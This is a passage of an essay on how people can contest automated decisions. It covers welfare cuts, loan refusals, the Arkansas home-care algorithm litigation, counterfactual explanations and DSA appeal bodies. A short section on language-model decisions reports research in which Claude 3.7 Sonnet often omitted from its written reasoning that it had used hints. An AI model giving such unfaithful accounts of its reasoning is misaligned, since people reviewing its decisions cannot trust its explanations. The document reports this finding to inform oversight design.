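Rosa might also ask an AI assistant whether to drop her appeal. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test how assistants handle such requests. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting in one's environment, and chose six behaviours that they think support it. Language models wrote 500 simulated requests for each behaviour, and another model scored the assistants' answers by deducting points for listed faults.

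| Behaviour | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so the scores do not describe the assistants people use now.

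Whether the scores measure agency is also debatable. To test deferral, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. This would protect Rosa from a careless answer, but if she has weighed her options and wants a frank recommendation, refusing to give one may leave her less able to act. When 468 people rated a sample of answers, they agreed with one another only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model that marked the answers agreed more closely with their average rating (0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to treat its scores as targets.

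### Finding out what matters to people

If designers cannot use a formula to determine which options matter, they have to ask people. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in human–computer interaction, is one way to do this. It combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies the people and values at stake, empirical work studies what those people need and experience, and technical work builds and evaluates designs. Findings from each can change the others. The agency might begin with claimants and caseworkers, then learn from interviews that a stopped payment first hurts claimants' children or landlords. These are indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects even though they never use it.

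Designers should not simply adopt whatever values these people express. As Van de Poel notes, some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, which does not make discrimination valuable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven therefore start from the values in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, treating dignity as the basis for freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. To define dignity more precisely, they use the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's three ways of violating it: humiliating people, treating them as interchangeable means to an end, and rejecting what they have to contribute. To avoid humiliating Rosa, the agency might have to hear from her before sending a letter that accuses her of fraud. To avoid rejecting what she has to contribute, it might have to accept evidence in her own words.

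Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that if no available design satisfies an important norm, the institution should not use AI for that activity. By that standard, an agency that cannot afford to read people's replies to its decisions should not automate those decisions.

### Features of a contestable system

Designers can take some requirements from Alfrink's framework, which collects features from the research literature on contestable AI. Each of these features would be useful in Rosa's case.

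| Feature | What it provides | Use in Rosa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the software can do alone | A second system compares dates of birth and sends mismatches to an employee |
| Interactive controls | Ways to correct or override a decision | A caseworker marks the payroll record as another person's and restarts payment |
| Explanations | How the system reached the decision, and why it is justified | The notice names the employer and the rule on earnings |
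| Intervention requests | Human review, with help from representatives or other affected people | Rosa or an adviser discusses the record with a reviewer |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documents and tests that outsiders can use to examine the system | An auditor checks how often name matching picks the wrong person |

The framework also describes six practices for the people who build and run the system. Before building it, they anticipate harms and can make contestability a condition of accepting the finished product. During design, they use what Alfrink calls agonistic approaches, in which affected people argue with developers about how the data should represent them. For instance, a claimants' group might object to treating any payroll entry as proof of a job. Developers check quality during development and after launch, when they can use corrections and appeals to find what to repair. Throughout,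 they teach users the system's limits and allow outside bodies to oversee it.

The framework came from a review of a small number of academic papers, so it reflects what researchers have proposed more than what has worked. It also includes little about timing. An agency could install all five features and still stop Rosa's payments on the first day. The dignity chain prevents this but has nothing like the auditor's check on name matching, so a design team would benefit from using both.

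### When values conflict

If the software flags 1,000 people a month and correctly identifies 950 of them as no longer eligible, paying those 950 for another 28 days costs 855,000 a month, or 900 per person. Van de Poel describes four strategies for handling such conflicts between values.

One strategy is to put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total. Suppose that cutting the reply period to 14 days would save 427,500 a month, but ten more wrongly flagged people would fail to reply in time. The agency then has to decide whether protecting each of them is worth 42,750. This at least makes the trade explicit, but it implies that the agency may withhold a hearing that costs too much, which contradicts the dignitary argument. A second strategy is to set a minimum standard for each value, perhaps 21 days for claimants and a cap on unrecovered payments, and accept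 any design that meets both.

The other two try to remove the conflict. The agency could redefine protecting public money to mean reclaiming continued payments only from people who hid their earnings, which would also make it safer for honest claimants to reply. Or it could change the design, for example by sending Rosa a message that asks whether she works for the employer in the record before anyone makes a decision. Her answer would settle many matches, both mistaken and correct. The agency should try this first, since it might make the choice between 14 and 28 days matter much less.

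One person's agency can also conflict with another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase a user's influence in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. Depending on the condition, a bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts. They compare this to a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. Similarly, some claimants with software that files long appeals for them might take up the reviewers' time and delay everyone else. The grid worlds show how this can happen but don't measure how often it happens in real institutions. Heitzig and Potham would address it by giving more weight to the people with the least power. On their scale, two people with 2 bits of power each score better than one person with 4 bits and another with none.

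Somebody has to settle these conflicts. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which discusses how to put a set of data values into practice, suggests inviting representatives of all interest groups, but says this takes a lot of work. Its alternative is a smaller group that records its choices so that it can account for them. Some affected people, such as those who have just lost their income, are unlikely to attend a design workshop. Van de Poel also warns that negotiation among those who do attend may suit powerful participants and neglect marginal ones.

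The participants can accept the same requirement for different reasons. A claimants' group may want payments to continue for the sake of dignity, while a finance ministry may want the same because wrongly stopping payments leads to expensive lawsuits. Where the participants cannot agree, a public agency's design team should not decide alone how long people keep their income, because that is a choice about the rule, and legislators can answer to the public for it.

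### Whether dignity can be specified

A deeper objection is that dignity is the wrong kind of thing to break into requirements. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a warning by Andrew Selbst and colleagues about the "formalism trap", the mistaken belief that mathematics can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. Such concepts depend on context and procedure, and people dispute them. A written requirement may also encourage officials to do only what it specifies.

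Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) show how far one might take specification in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*. They model a challenge as a formal dialogue in which each side must dispute the other's last argument or lose. The agency claims that Rosa has a job and cites the payroll record, and she replies that the date of birth on it is not hers. This works well for her, but if a computer is to judge the dispute, the institution needs a strict list of allowed arguments. Another claimant might have taken a job and left within a week because she could not get her wheelchair into the building. If the list leaves out that argument, she cannot make it, however fairly the system handles those it includes. Dignum and colleagues accept that people might contest the list too.

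The objection is right about the reviewer's attitude. The agency can require that reviewers have twenty minutes for each case and the power to reverse the decision, but it cannot write a test for whether they listen. The objection is much weaker against requirements that rule out particular wrongs. People who disagree about what dignity is can still agree that stopping someone's income before she can answer violates it, and the agency can check whether it has done so. To assess whether reviewers listen, the agency could ask claimants, including those who lost, whether the reviewer answered their main point, and have someone outside the agency read a sample of the replies.

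## What a person needs to know to prove a decision wrong

A claimant whose letter explains the loss of her benefit only as "change of circumstances, code 14" can appeal, but the letter gives her no specific claim to dispute. She needs to know that the agency has made a decision, that it used software in making it, what data the software used, and how and by when she can object. If she doesn't know about the software, she may spend her hearing arguing with an employee who only typed in the answers. Seeing the data can settle simple cases at once. If the bank had sent Aisha the figures on her file, including 600 a month for a car loan, she would have found its mistake.

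Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports the conclusions of a January 2024 workshop on automated decision-making in US government, whose participants included officials, technologists and lawyers for claimants. It recommends that agencies give individuals notice they can understand and act on, and that they notify the public before deciding to adopt an automated system. Two courts found that Arkansas had done neither when it automated decisions about home care.

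### Home care in Arkansas

ARChoices, a Medicaid programme in Arkansas, pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until January 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care they should get. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state wanted a more objective method than nurses' discretion.

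The news report *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes Tammy Dobbs, a wheelchair user with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not changed. Neither she nor the assessor who entered her answers seemed to understand why. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented claimants, reports that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours by May 2016. The official in charge and senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. The department had also lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. The whole algorithm fitted on about 20 printed pages, so secrecy was not the main obstacle.

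Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued over her reduced hours. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer asked Brant Fries, who had developed the method, to work out her group from her assessment. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had reduced care for about 19% of recipients, but he called the choice between versions marginal and denied that it was an error. The vendor accepted that it had also miscoded cerebral palsy, a mistake that affected hundreds of people, most of whom lost hours.

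Jacobs could have checked every answer on her assessment without finding the fault, because it was in the software. The judge, D. P. Marshall, ruled that the department had not told her enough about why it was cutting her care. The department then began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. Such a list helps someone whose nurse recorded an answer wrongly, but it does not show which change led to the cut. For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

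According to one of the claimants' lawyers, 196 people appealed before the ruling and only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. This is weak evidence that the other 187 decisions were right, since neither side could check the calculation. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their claim to the lost hours, although the department itself had failed to notice the mistake. Others thought these people should be compensated.

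According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a state judge found in May 2018 that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly. The department adopted a new rule, then switched to a different assessment and algorithm in January 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports a later lawsuit claiming that notices under the new system again failed to explain the cuts. Neither earlier ruling decided how many hours of care anyone needed.

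Legal Aid of Arkansas advised people who received an unclear notice to tell the hearing officer, "I do not know what I must prove in order to keep my hours." Better notices would have solved part of this problem. The other part is knowing what evidence would show the decision was wrong, which is harder when the software is a statistical model that nobody can work through by hand.

### Two ways to be wrong

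What Aisha has to prove depends on which error she alleges. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the refusal wrong about her (normatively incorrect) if she would have repaid, and wrong given her data (epistemically incorrect) if her true chance of repaying is above the bank's threshold. They consider proof of the first error the stronger ground for reversal, but it is often unavailable, because nobody can observe today whether Aisha will repay a mortgage over 25 years. A student accused of cheating has a better chance of proving the decision wrong, because the alleged cheating is in the past and her drafts may show that she did the work herself.

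### What explanation methods can prove

Several methods explain a model without access to its internals, by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. A loan applicant can then compare the result with a rule of thumb about how lending should work.

| Method | What it produces | Rule of thumb it may contradict | What a contradiction proves if the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
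| Counterfactual | Slightly different data that would have changed the decision | Very similar people should get the same decision | A decision is wrong somewhere nearby |
| LIME | An estimate of whether each feature raises or lowers the score for similar cases | Asking for a larger loan should not improve the score | A score is wrong somewhere nearby |
| Anchors | Conditions that almost guarantee the same decision for similar cases | Certain facts are enough for approval | A decision is wrong somewhere nearby |

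LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) samples many cases close to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a straight-line formula to the scores. The proof in the table holds only if the formula fits them closely enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues tried these methods on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. One model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. LIME likewise showed her score rising with the amount requested. This looks absurd, but it does not prove that she should have got the loan, because the approval at 1,382 may be the mistake. The example also does not show how often such absurdities occur in real lending, because the model was deliberately crude. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in 70%.

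One of their counterexamples shows why the inference fails. Suppose a bank knows only each applicant's savings score x, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The threshold for approval is a 0.5 chance of repayment, so the bank should approve applicants who score above 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves only applicants who score between 0.25 and 0.75.

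1. An applicant has a savings score of 0.20. The model's estimate is 0.40, so the bank refuses her.
2. She learns that it would have approved her at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52.
3. The two scores are only 0.06 apart, and people with these scores should get the same decision.
4. The bank treats them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them.
5. The true chances are 0.20 and 0.26, both below the threshold. The mistake is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal is correct.

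(The published version uses 0.25 as the counterfactual, but there the estimate only equals the threshold and the bank would still refuse.)

Suppose another applicant has a score of 0.80. The model again estimates her chance at 0.40, and it would have approved her at a score of 0.74, which is also 0.06 away. This time the refusal is wrong, because her true chance is 0.80. Neither applicant can tell from how close her counterfactual is whether the bank made its mistake about her.

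LIME has the same weakness. It would report to applicants with scores of 0.60 and 0.80 that more savings lower the estimate, which is the reverse of the truth. Both would get this same report, even though the bank is right to approve the applicant at 0.60 and wrong to refuse the one at 0.80.

Although anchors look more promising, they don't help an applicant argue that she meets a condition that should be enough for approval. If she meets it and it really is enough, the bank was wrong to refuse her. But she already knew that the bank had refused her, and the anchor doesn't help her persuade it that her condition is enough.

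These methods can still give a reason to review a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. A bank that would lend an applicant 1,382 but not 1,344 should have to explain which decision is the mistake, and a reviewer can then examine the one that matters to the applicant.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: incorrect data, relevant facts the model did not use, and different results from equally good models.

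The clearest case is a decision based on incorrect data. Aisha has to prove that her debt payments are 1,300 a month, not 1,900, and someone has to run the corrected figure through the model. The rerun is necessary because many errors don't change the decision. If the only error had been an extra 50 a month for a store card, correcting it would have lowered her ratio from 47.5% to 46.25%, still well above the 36% she needed. If the corrected file passes, the bank can defend its decision only by questioning the model it uses for everyone else.

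Jacobs's case shows a gap in this argument. Running correct answers through the same faulty software again would have produced the same wrong number of hours, so she needed someone to do the calculation independently.

A person may also have evidence that the model cannot consider. An AI-writing detector might reasonably flag a student's essay based on the text alone, but the file's version history shows that she wrote it over three weeks. The philosophical basis for hearing such evidence is Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything relevant that they know.

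Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the institution interprets it perfectly. As stated, the theorem is guaranteed to hold only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 81% chance. The bank approves them all and 38 default. If new evidence shows that half of them have a 79% chance and half an 83% chance, the bank refuses the weaker half, 79 of whom would have repaid. It approves the stronger half, 17 of whom default, so it makes 96 mistakes instead of 38.

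But a threshold of 80% implies that a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good borrower. With that weighting, the cost of the bank's mistakes falls from 152 to 147. So the principle holds if the institution weighs its mistakes as its own threshold implies.

The assumption of perfect interpretation is harder to defend. Applicants submit the letters that help them and leave out the rest, and a reviewer may give a vivid story too much weight. The bank also has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant must explain why it changes her odds enough to matter. Considering the evidence still seems better than ignoring it, particularly where the legal test is broader than the software's. Lawfare argues that if the legal test for care is medical necessity, a claimant must be able to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. In Arkansas, only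 about 60 of the items on the assessment affected the number of hours of care.

### When equally good models disagree

A bank that trains its model twice on the same data may get two models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for Aisha. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the process starts from.

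Suppose the bank corrects Aisha's file and trains 20 equally good models. Thirteen refuse her and seven approve her. If approval is the correct decision, 13 of the 20 are wrong about her, or 65%. If refusal is correct, seven are wrong, or 35%. Either way, at least 35% are wrong. If the bank picked its model at random from such a group, the estimated lower bound on its chance of deciding her case wrongly is

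min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35.

This estimate relies on several assumptions:

- The bank has no good reason to think its own model better than the others.
- Aisha's data are now correct.
- The bank drew the 20 models fairly from all those its training process could have produced, and without looking at her case.

Twenty models is also a small sample. With seven approvals, the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

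Even if the bank grants all this, it need not accept that its refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. That figure is the chance of a mistake before anyone knows which model the bank has picked. Once the bank has picked a model that refuses her, its decision is wrong only if approval was correct, and no one can tell from the split alone whether it was. To put a probability on her refusal being wrong, someone would have to estimate how likely approval was to be correct. The bound is also the smaller of two shares, so it cannot exceed 50% and can never show that a decision is more likely wrong than right.

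The bank should accept that its method is unreliable for Aisha and that an arbitrary choice may have decided her application. That is a good reason to review the decision, but whether it is enough to reverse it depends on which side the doubt should count against. A school that punishes only when it is almost certain of guilt could not uphold an accusation if seven of 20 equally good detectors did not flag the student. A bank could reply that it lends only when it has good evidence that the applicant will repay, so doubt counts against the loan.

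The scores behind the split also matter. If they all lie between 0.79 and 0.81, the models largely agree and Aisha is a borderline case. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, the bank knows little about people like her, and a reviewer should look for other evidence. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is correct, because all 20 models might have refused her with the old car loan still on file.

### What counterfactuals reveal

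A counterfactual can be much stronger evidence of discrimination than of a bad prediction. If an employer's model would have given a woman an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has a complaint even if the model predicted her performance accurately. Huang and Grote think such a counterfactual may be enough by itself to contest the decision. They would let her use it even if a smaller change, such as another year's experience, would also have got her the interview.

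A counterfactual could have shown Kyle Behm that a better personality score would have got him an interview. But to prove the rejection wrong, he would also have had to connect the score to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help with this, but another applicant with the same score might not have any.

Checking for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals. A rejected applicant might have got an interview if both her race and her sex had been different, but not if only one had been. Testing every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics with two possible values each, and 1,023 for ten such characteristics. A model that isn't given race could pass all these tests and still discriminate by using postcodes as a proxy for it.

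For other failures, a counterfactual helps only if it happens to concern the right feature. Aisha finds the old car loan if the bank gives her a target ratio, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, needs medical knowledge to use a counterfactual about his diet. An institution that expects a challenge can also choose an explanation that is true but useless, such as telling Behm that he would have got the job if he had a PhD.

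### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could ask what would have happened if his personality score had been higher, and then if he were of a different race. This would make it harder for the employer to withhold an awkward answer and would use facts about his life that only he knows.

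A person challenging a decision might not realise which facts matter, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change in her routine. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a summary of the features that generally influence the model most, along with a caseworker who knows the field and has seen earlier challenges. Someone with only a few queries could test their most plausible suspicions first or spread the queries across different kinds of feature.

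Queries work best after the person has seen her file. Suppose the bank allows Aisha five queries. If she has the file, she needs only one, in which she sets her debt payments to 1,300. If she doesn't, she could use all five on her income, deposit and length of employment without ever testing the effect of the car loan.

### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Most of the information people need would not give away a company's model, although companies may object that it would. Aisha's debt payments are facts about her, and a few answers about changes to her file would tell a competitor little. If a challenge does depend on the formula, an independent expert can examine it in confidence, as Fries could have done for Jacobs.

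When Idaho cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42%, it refused to reveal its formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit later revealed that the state had built the formula on badly flawed data, most of which it had discarded. Lawfare recommends that government contracts require vendors to make their systems contestable and stop them from using trade secrecy to block challenges. An agency has the most power to insist on these terms before it signs the contract.

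Gaming is a more serious worry for self-reported answers than for documented facts. If people learn that a test rewards certain answers, they can give those answers next time. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged find this easier, so disclosure could increase inequality. But someone who contests a past decision has to prove what was true when the institution made it. Even if Aisha knows the target ratio, she still needs a bank statement showing that she had paid off her car. So an institution can answer queries about documented facts fairly freely and be more careful with self-reported answers or fraud checks, where a caseworker or tribunal could run the tests instead.

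Privacy sets a firmer limit, because with enough queries someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about the people in its training data. Allowing only ten queries per person may not prevent this, since 5,000 refused applicants who pooled their answers would have 50,000. The bank could reveal only whether the decision changes, not the exact score, and let applicants test changes only to their own files. It could also add random noise to its answers, as some privacy methods do, but this might give a false result to someone close to the threshold. Huang and Grote would settle the trade-off according to the stakes, which suggests allowing more queries about a lost home than about a small loan.

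### When a language model decides

A language model could read Aisha's whole application and write her a fluent letter explaining that her debts are too high for her income, even if something else led to the refusal. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which test questions included hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. The test did not involve decisions about people, and newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's explanation of its decision as evidence of what influenced it.

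Queries are more useful here than explanations because they test what the model does. If the bank changes only Aisha's name and the refusal becomes an approval, her name may have mattered, even if the letter gives a different reason. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so one changed result could be chance. The bank should run both versions many times. If it gets 13 refusals in 20 runs with her real name and 12 in 20 with another, it has no evidence that the name mattered.

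The bank can also measure disagreement easily by running the unchanged file repeatedly. If 20 runs produce 13 refusals and seven approvals, the bank has found the same split as before without training 20 models. It has less excuse for relying on a single run, since it could have discovered the problem before writing to her.

To make any of this possible, the bank has to keep everything the model received, including her documents and the bank's instructions, and record the model's version and settings. A list of features is no longer enough, because the model may have responded to a phrase in her covering letter. If the vendor has since withdrawn that version, nobody can rerun the decision, and the bank should reconsider her application from the start.

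There may also be no probability or threshold to judge the decision against. The bank therefore needs written lending criteria, and it should treat the reason in the letter as its own reason for refusing. If Aisha proves that her debts are not too high, the bank should withdraw the refusal or give another reason that she can answer, even if nobody can establish what caused the model's refusal.

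## Designing the appeal procedure

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing against moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. It was applying the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta, which owns both platforms, promised changes that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. The company has four months to add a text box and room for three files to its appeals.

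Laws differ in how many of these details they settle. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) uses a distinction by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban between contestation rules, which set deadlines and forms in advance, and contestation standards, which give people a right to contest but leave the rest to others. The DSA is closer to a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR is mostly a standard, so a bank that follows it has to design most of the procedure itself.

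### Who hears the appeal

Most appeals start with an internal review by the institution's own staff. The person may then be able to take the case to an ombudsman, an independent body that handles complaints about a sector or about government. If Aisha's bank were British, she could take its refusal to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A British benefit claimant who loses an internal review can appeal to a tribunal, which is like a court but less formal. For some disability benefits, a doctor and a person with experience of disability hear the case with the judge.

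Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, received more than a million appeals in 2021 and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. It picks cases that raise general questions, much as a supreme court does, so it can do almost nothing for most people who appeal.

The DSA gives all users two stages of appeal. Platforms must run a free internal complaint system, and users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, all currently free to users.

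| Model | Who decides | What they ask | Effect on the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The institution's staff | Whether the decision followed its rules | It changes its own decision |
| Financial ombudsman (UK) | Independent staff | What is fair and reasonable | Binding if the customer accepts |
| Benefits tribunal (UK) | A judge, sometimes with specialists | What the correct decision is | Binding, with a further appeal on points of law |
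| Oversight Board | Members from outside Meta | Whether the decision fits Meta's rules and values and human rights | Binding for the post, advisory on policy |
| DSA complaint system | The platform, under qualified staff | Whether the law or the platform's rules justify the decision | It changes its own decision |
| DSA dispute body | A certified outside body | Much the same | Not binding |

### Who may appeal, and with whose help

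Letting the applicant appeal is usually enough for a mortgage decision. A platform's decision to leave a post up can harm people who did not write it, so the DSA also lets someone who reported the post challenge that decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of cases, up to March 2026, at one of the outside bodies that hear these disputes. Of the disputes the body could accept, 44% were from people who wanted an account back, 16% from people who wanted their own content restored, and 39% from people who wanted the platform to remove something.

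Organisations can bring disputes too. Three groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre could see the post, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. Such groups know the rules and notice patterns that no single user would, but their disputes could also make individuals wait longer. To appeal a decision about a loan or a benefit, an organisation should normally need the affected person's permission, unless the same fault has harmed many people. When Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy, making hundreds of people prove the error one by one would have been wasteful.

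People also need help with their appeals. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for spotting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest a decision depended heavily on their dealings with officials and third parties. An online form that only the account holder can open therefore shuts out a neighbour or adviser who would know what to write.

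### Deadlines

A short deadline keeps the evidence fresh and lets the institution treat its decisions as final. Sometimes it also protects other people, such as the applicant who got the warehouse job that Marek wanted. But people often find out late that something went wrong. Platform users have at least six months to complain under the DSA, whereas a British benefit claimant normally has one month to ask for reconsideration, which officials can extend for a good reason. The time should start when the person receives reasons she can understand. Otherwise a claimant who receives "change of circumstances, code 14" uses up her month finding out what that means.

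The institution needs a deadline as well. CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, guidance from the Czech telecoms regulator, gives the DSA bodies 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. That wait may be tolerable in a dispute over a photograph but not for someone whose income depends on her account.

### Whether the decision takes effect meanwhile

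Rosa's agency keeps paying her until a reviewer has considered her reply. It also has to decide whether to keep paying if the reviewer rules against her and she appeals to a tribunal. Under US Medicaid rules, people who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keep their services, but the state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

Let s be the chance that the appeal succeeds, H the harm of wrongly leaving the person without the benefit, and C the cost of wrongly continuing it. The agency does less expected damage by continuing to pay if

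sH > (1 − s)C.

If 30% of appeals succeed, a decision should be paused during appeal only when the harm of wrongly enforcing it (H) is more than 2.3 times the harm of wrongly delaying it (C). An agency that wrongly pays Rosa 900 during her appeal loses at most 900, and may get it back. If it wrongly stops the money and she loses her flat, the harm is many times greater, so it should keep paying until the appeal is decided. The same calculation can favour immediate action, for instance against an account sending fraudulent investment offers, because each day of delay creates new victims.

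An institution usually cannot suspend a refusal in this way. Suspending Aisha's, for example, would mean lending her the money. But it can stop the delay from making a successful appeal worthless. The bank could hold the interest rate it was offering on the day she applied, and Marek's employer could keep one vacancy open for a week.

### Who must prove what

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the burden of proof should fall on the operator, who should have to show that the decision was fair and followed the relevant norms, and not on the person contesting it. The paper is right that the operator should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, at least when an institution takes away something a person already has. But someone who claims a benefit for the first time normally has to show that she qualifies.

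It makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever has it. Aisha can get the statement showing that she paid off her car, but only the bank can produce the data and model version behind its refusal. If the bank has lost them, the reviewer should ignore the bank's score when deciding the appeal.

Appeals Centre Europe applies a strong version of this principle. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, or 72%. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Unlike a court's default judgment, the Centre's decisions do not bind the platform, so it loses little by sending nothing. The Centre hears every week from frustrated users whose cases it could not examine.

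### On paper or in person

Written appeals are cheap, and people can prepare them in their own time. But in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court thought them unrealistic for most welfare recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. A conversation also lets the reviewer ask about something the appellant did not know was important. For example, Rosa might write two pages about her honesty and leave out her date of birth, which is all the reviewer needs.

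Institutions could decide appeals from written submissions by default, offer a call or meeting to anyone who asks, and always offer one before they reject an appeal that depends on whether a person is telling the truth. Lawfare recommends testing the appeal process with realistic cases before launch. Even a brief trial with users should reveal if a form has no space to write.

### A fresh decision or a check for error

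A reviewer can either check whether the first decision was reasonable given the material available at the time, or decide afresh what the right answer is. Checking for error is quicker and keeps decisions consistent, but it would not help Aisha, because the refusal was reasonable given a file that showed the old car loan. A reviewer therefore has to look at the facts afresh, including any evidence the software never had.

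The case for restraint is stronger when it comes to the rule. If each reviewer at the bank chose her own threshold, applicants with the same record would get different answers depending on who read their appeals. Appeals Centre Europe similarly applies the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights, rather than writing its own. An applicant who objects to the threshold has to complain to whoever can change it.

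An appeal body that decides a case afresh also needs a rule about which date's circumstances count. British benefits tribunals may consider new evidence, but only about circumstances that existed when the agency decided. Under that rule, if the bank had refused Aisha in the summer, she would win her appeal with a bank statement from the spring. If she had paid off the loan after the refusal, she would have to apply again.

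### Remedies and reasons

Reversing the decision is sometimes not enough. When a user in Romania challenged a suspension for hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike against the account. Otherwise the strike would have counted against the user next time. A credit refusal may also require correcting the credit bureau's record, and if somebody else already has Marek's job, the employer might owe him compensation or an interview for the next one. Sending a case back to the institution for a new decision is risky if the same software will make it. Abiri adds that remedies should fix rules as well as individual outcomes.

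The reviewer should give written reasons that answer the person's main argument, especially when she loses. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) points out that good reasons help people decide what to do next. Someone with a persuasive opinion in her favour may take the platform to court, and someone who understands why she lost may decide to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

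### A stage outside the institution

Only internal systems can handle the volume of appeals on large platforms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through these systems and that platforms reversed about 30%. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025 and had to reject 4,281 of them, about half because they fell outside the DSA's scheme. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 in its reporting year, of which 12,400 were eligible. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People choose which decisions to dispute, so this rate does not mean that platforms get most decisions wrong.

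The outside body has to be independent of both sides. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists financial independence among the conditions for certification. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *what we can learn from the first digital services act* notes that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The centre's record shows little sign of favouring Meta. If anything, the present incentives may favour users, because they choose which body gets the case and platforms pay that body regardless of who wins.

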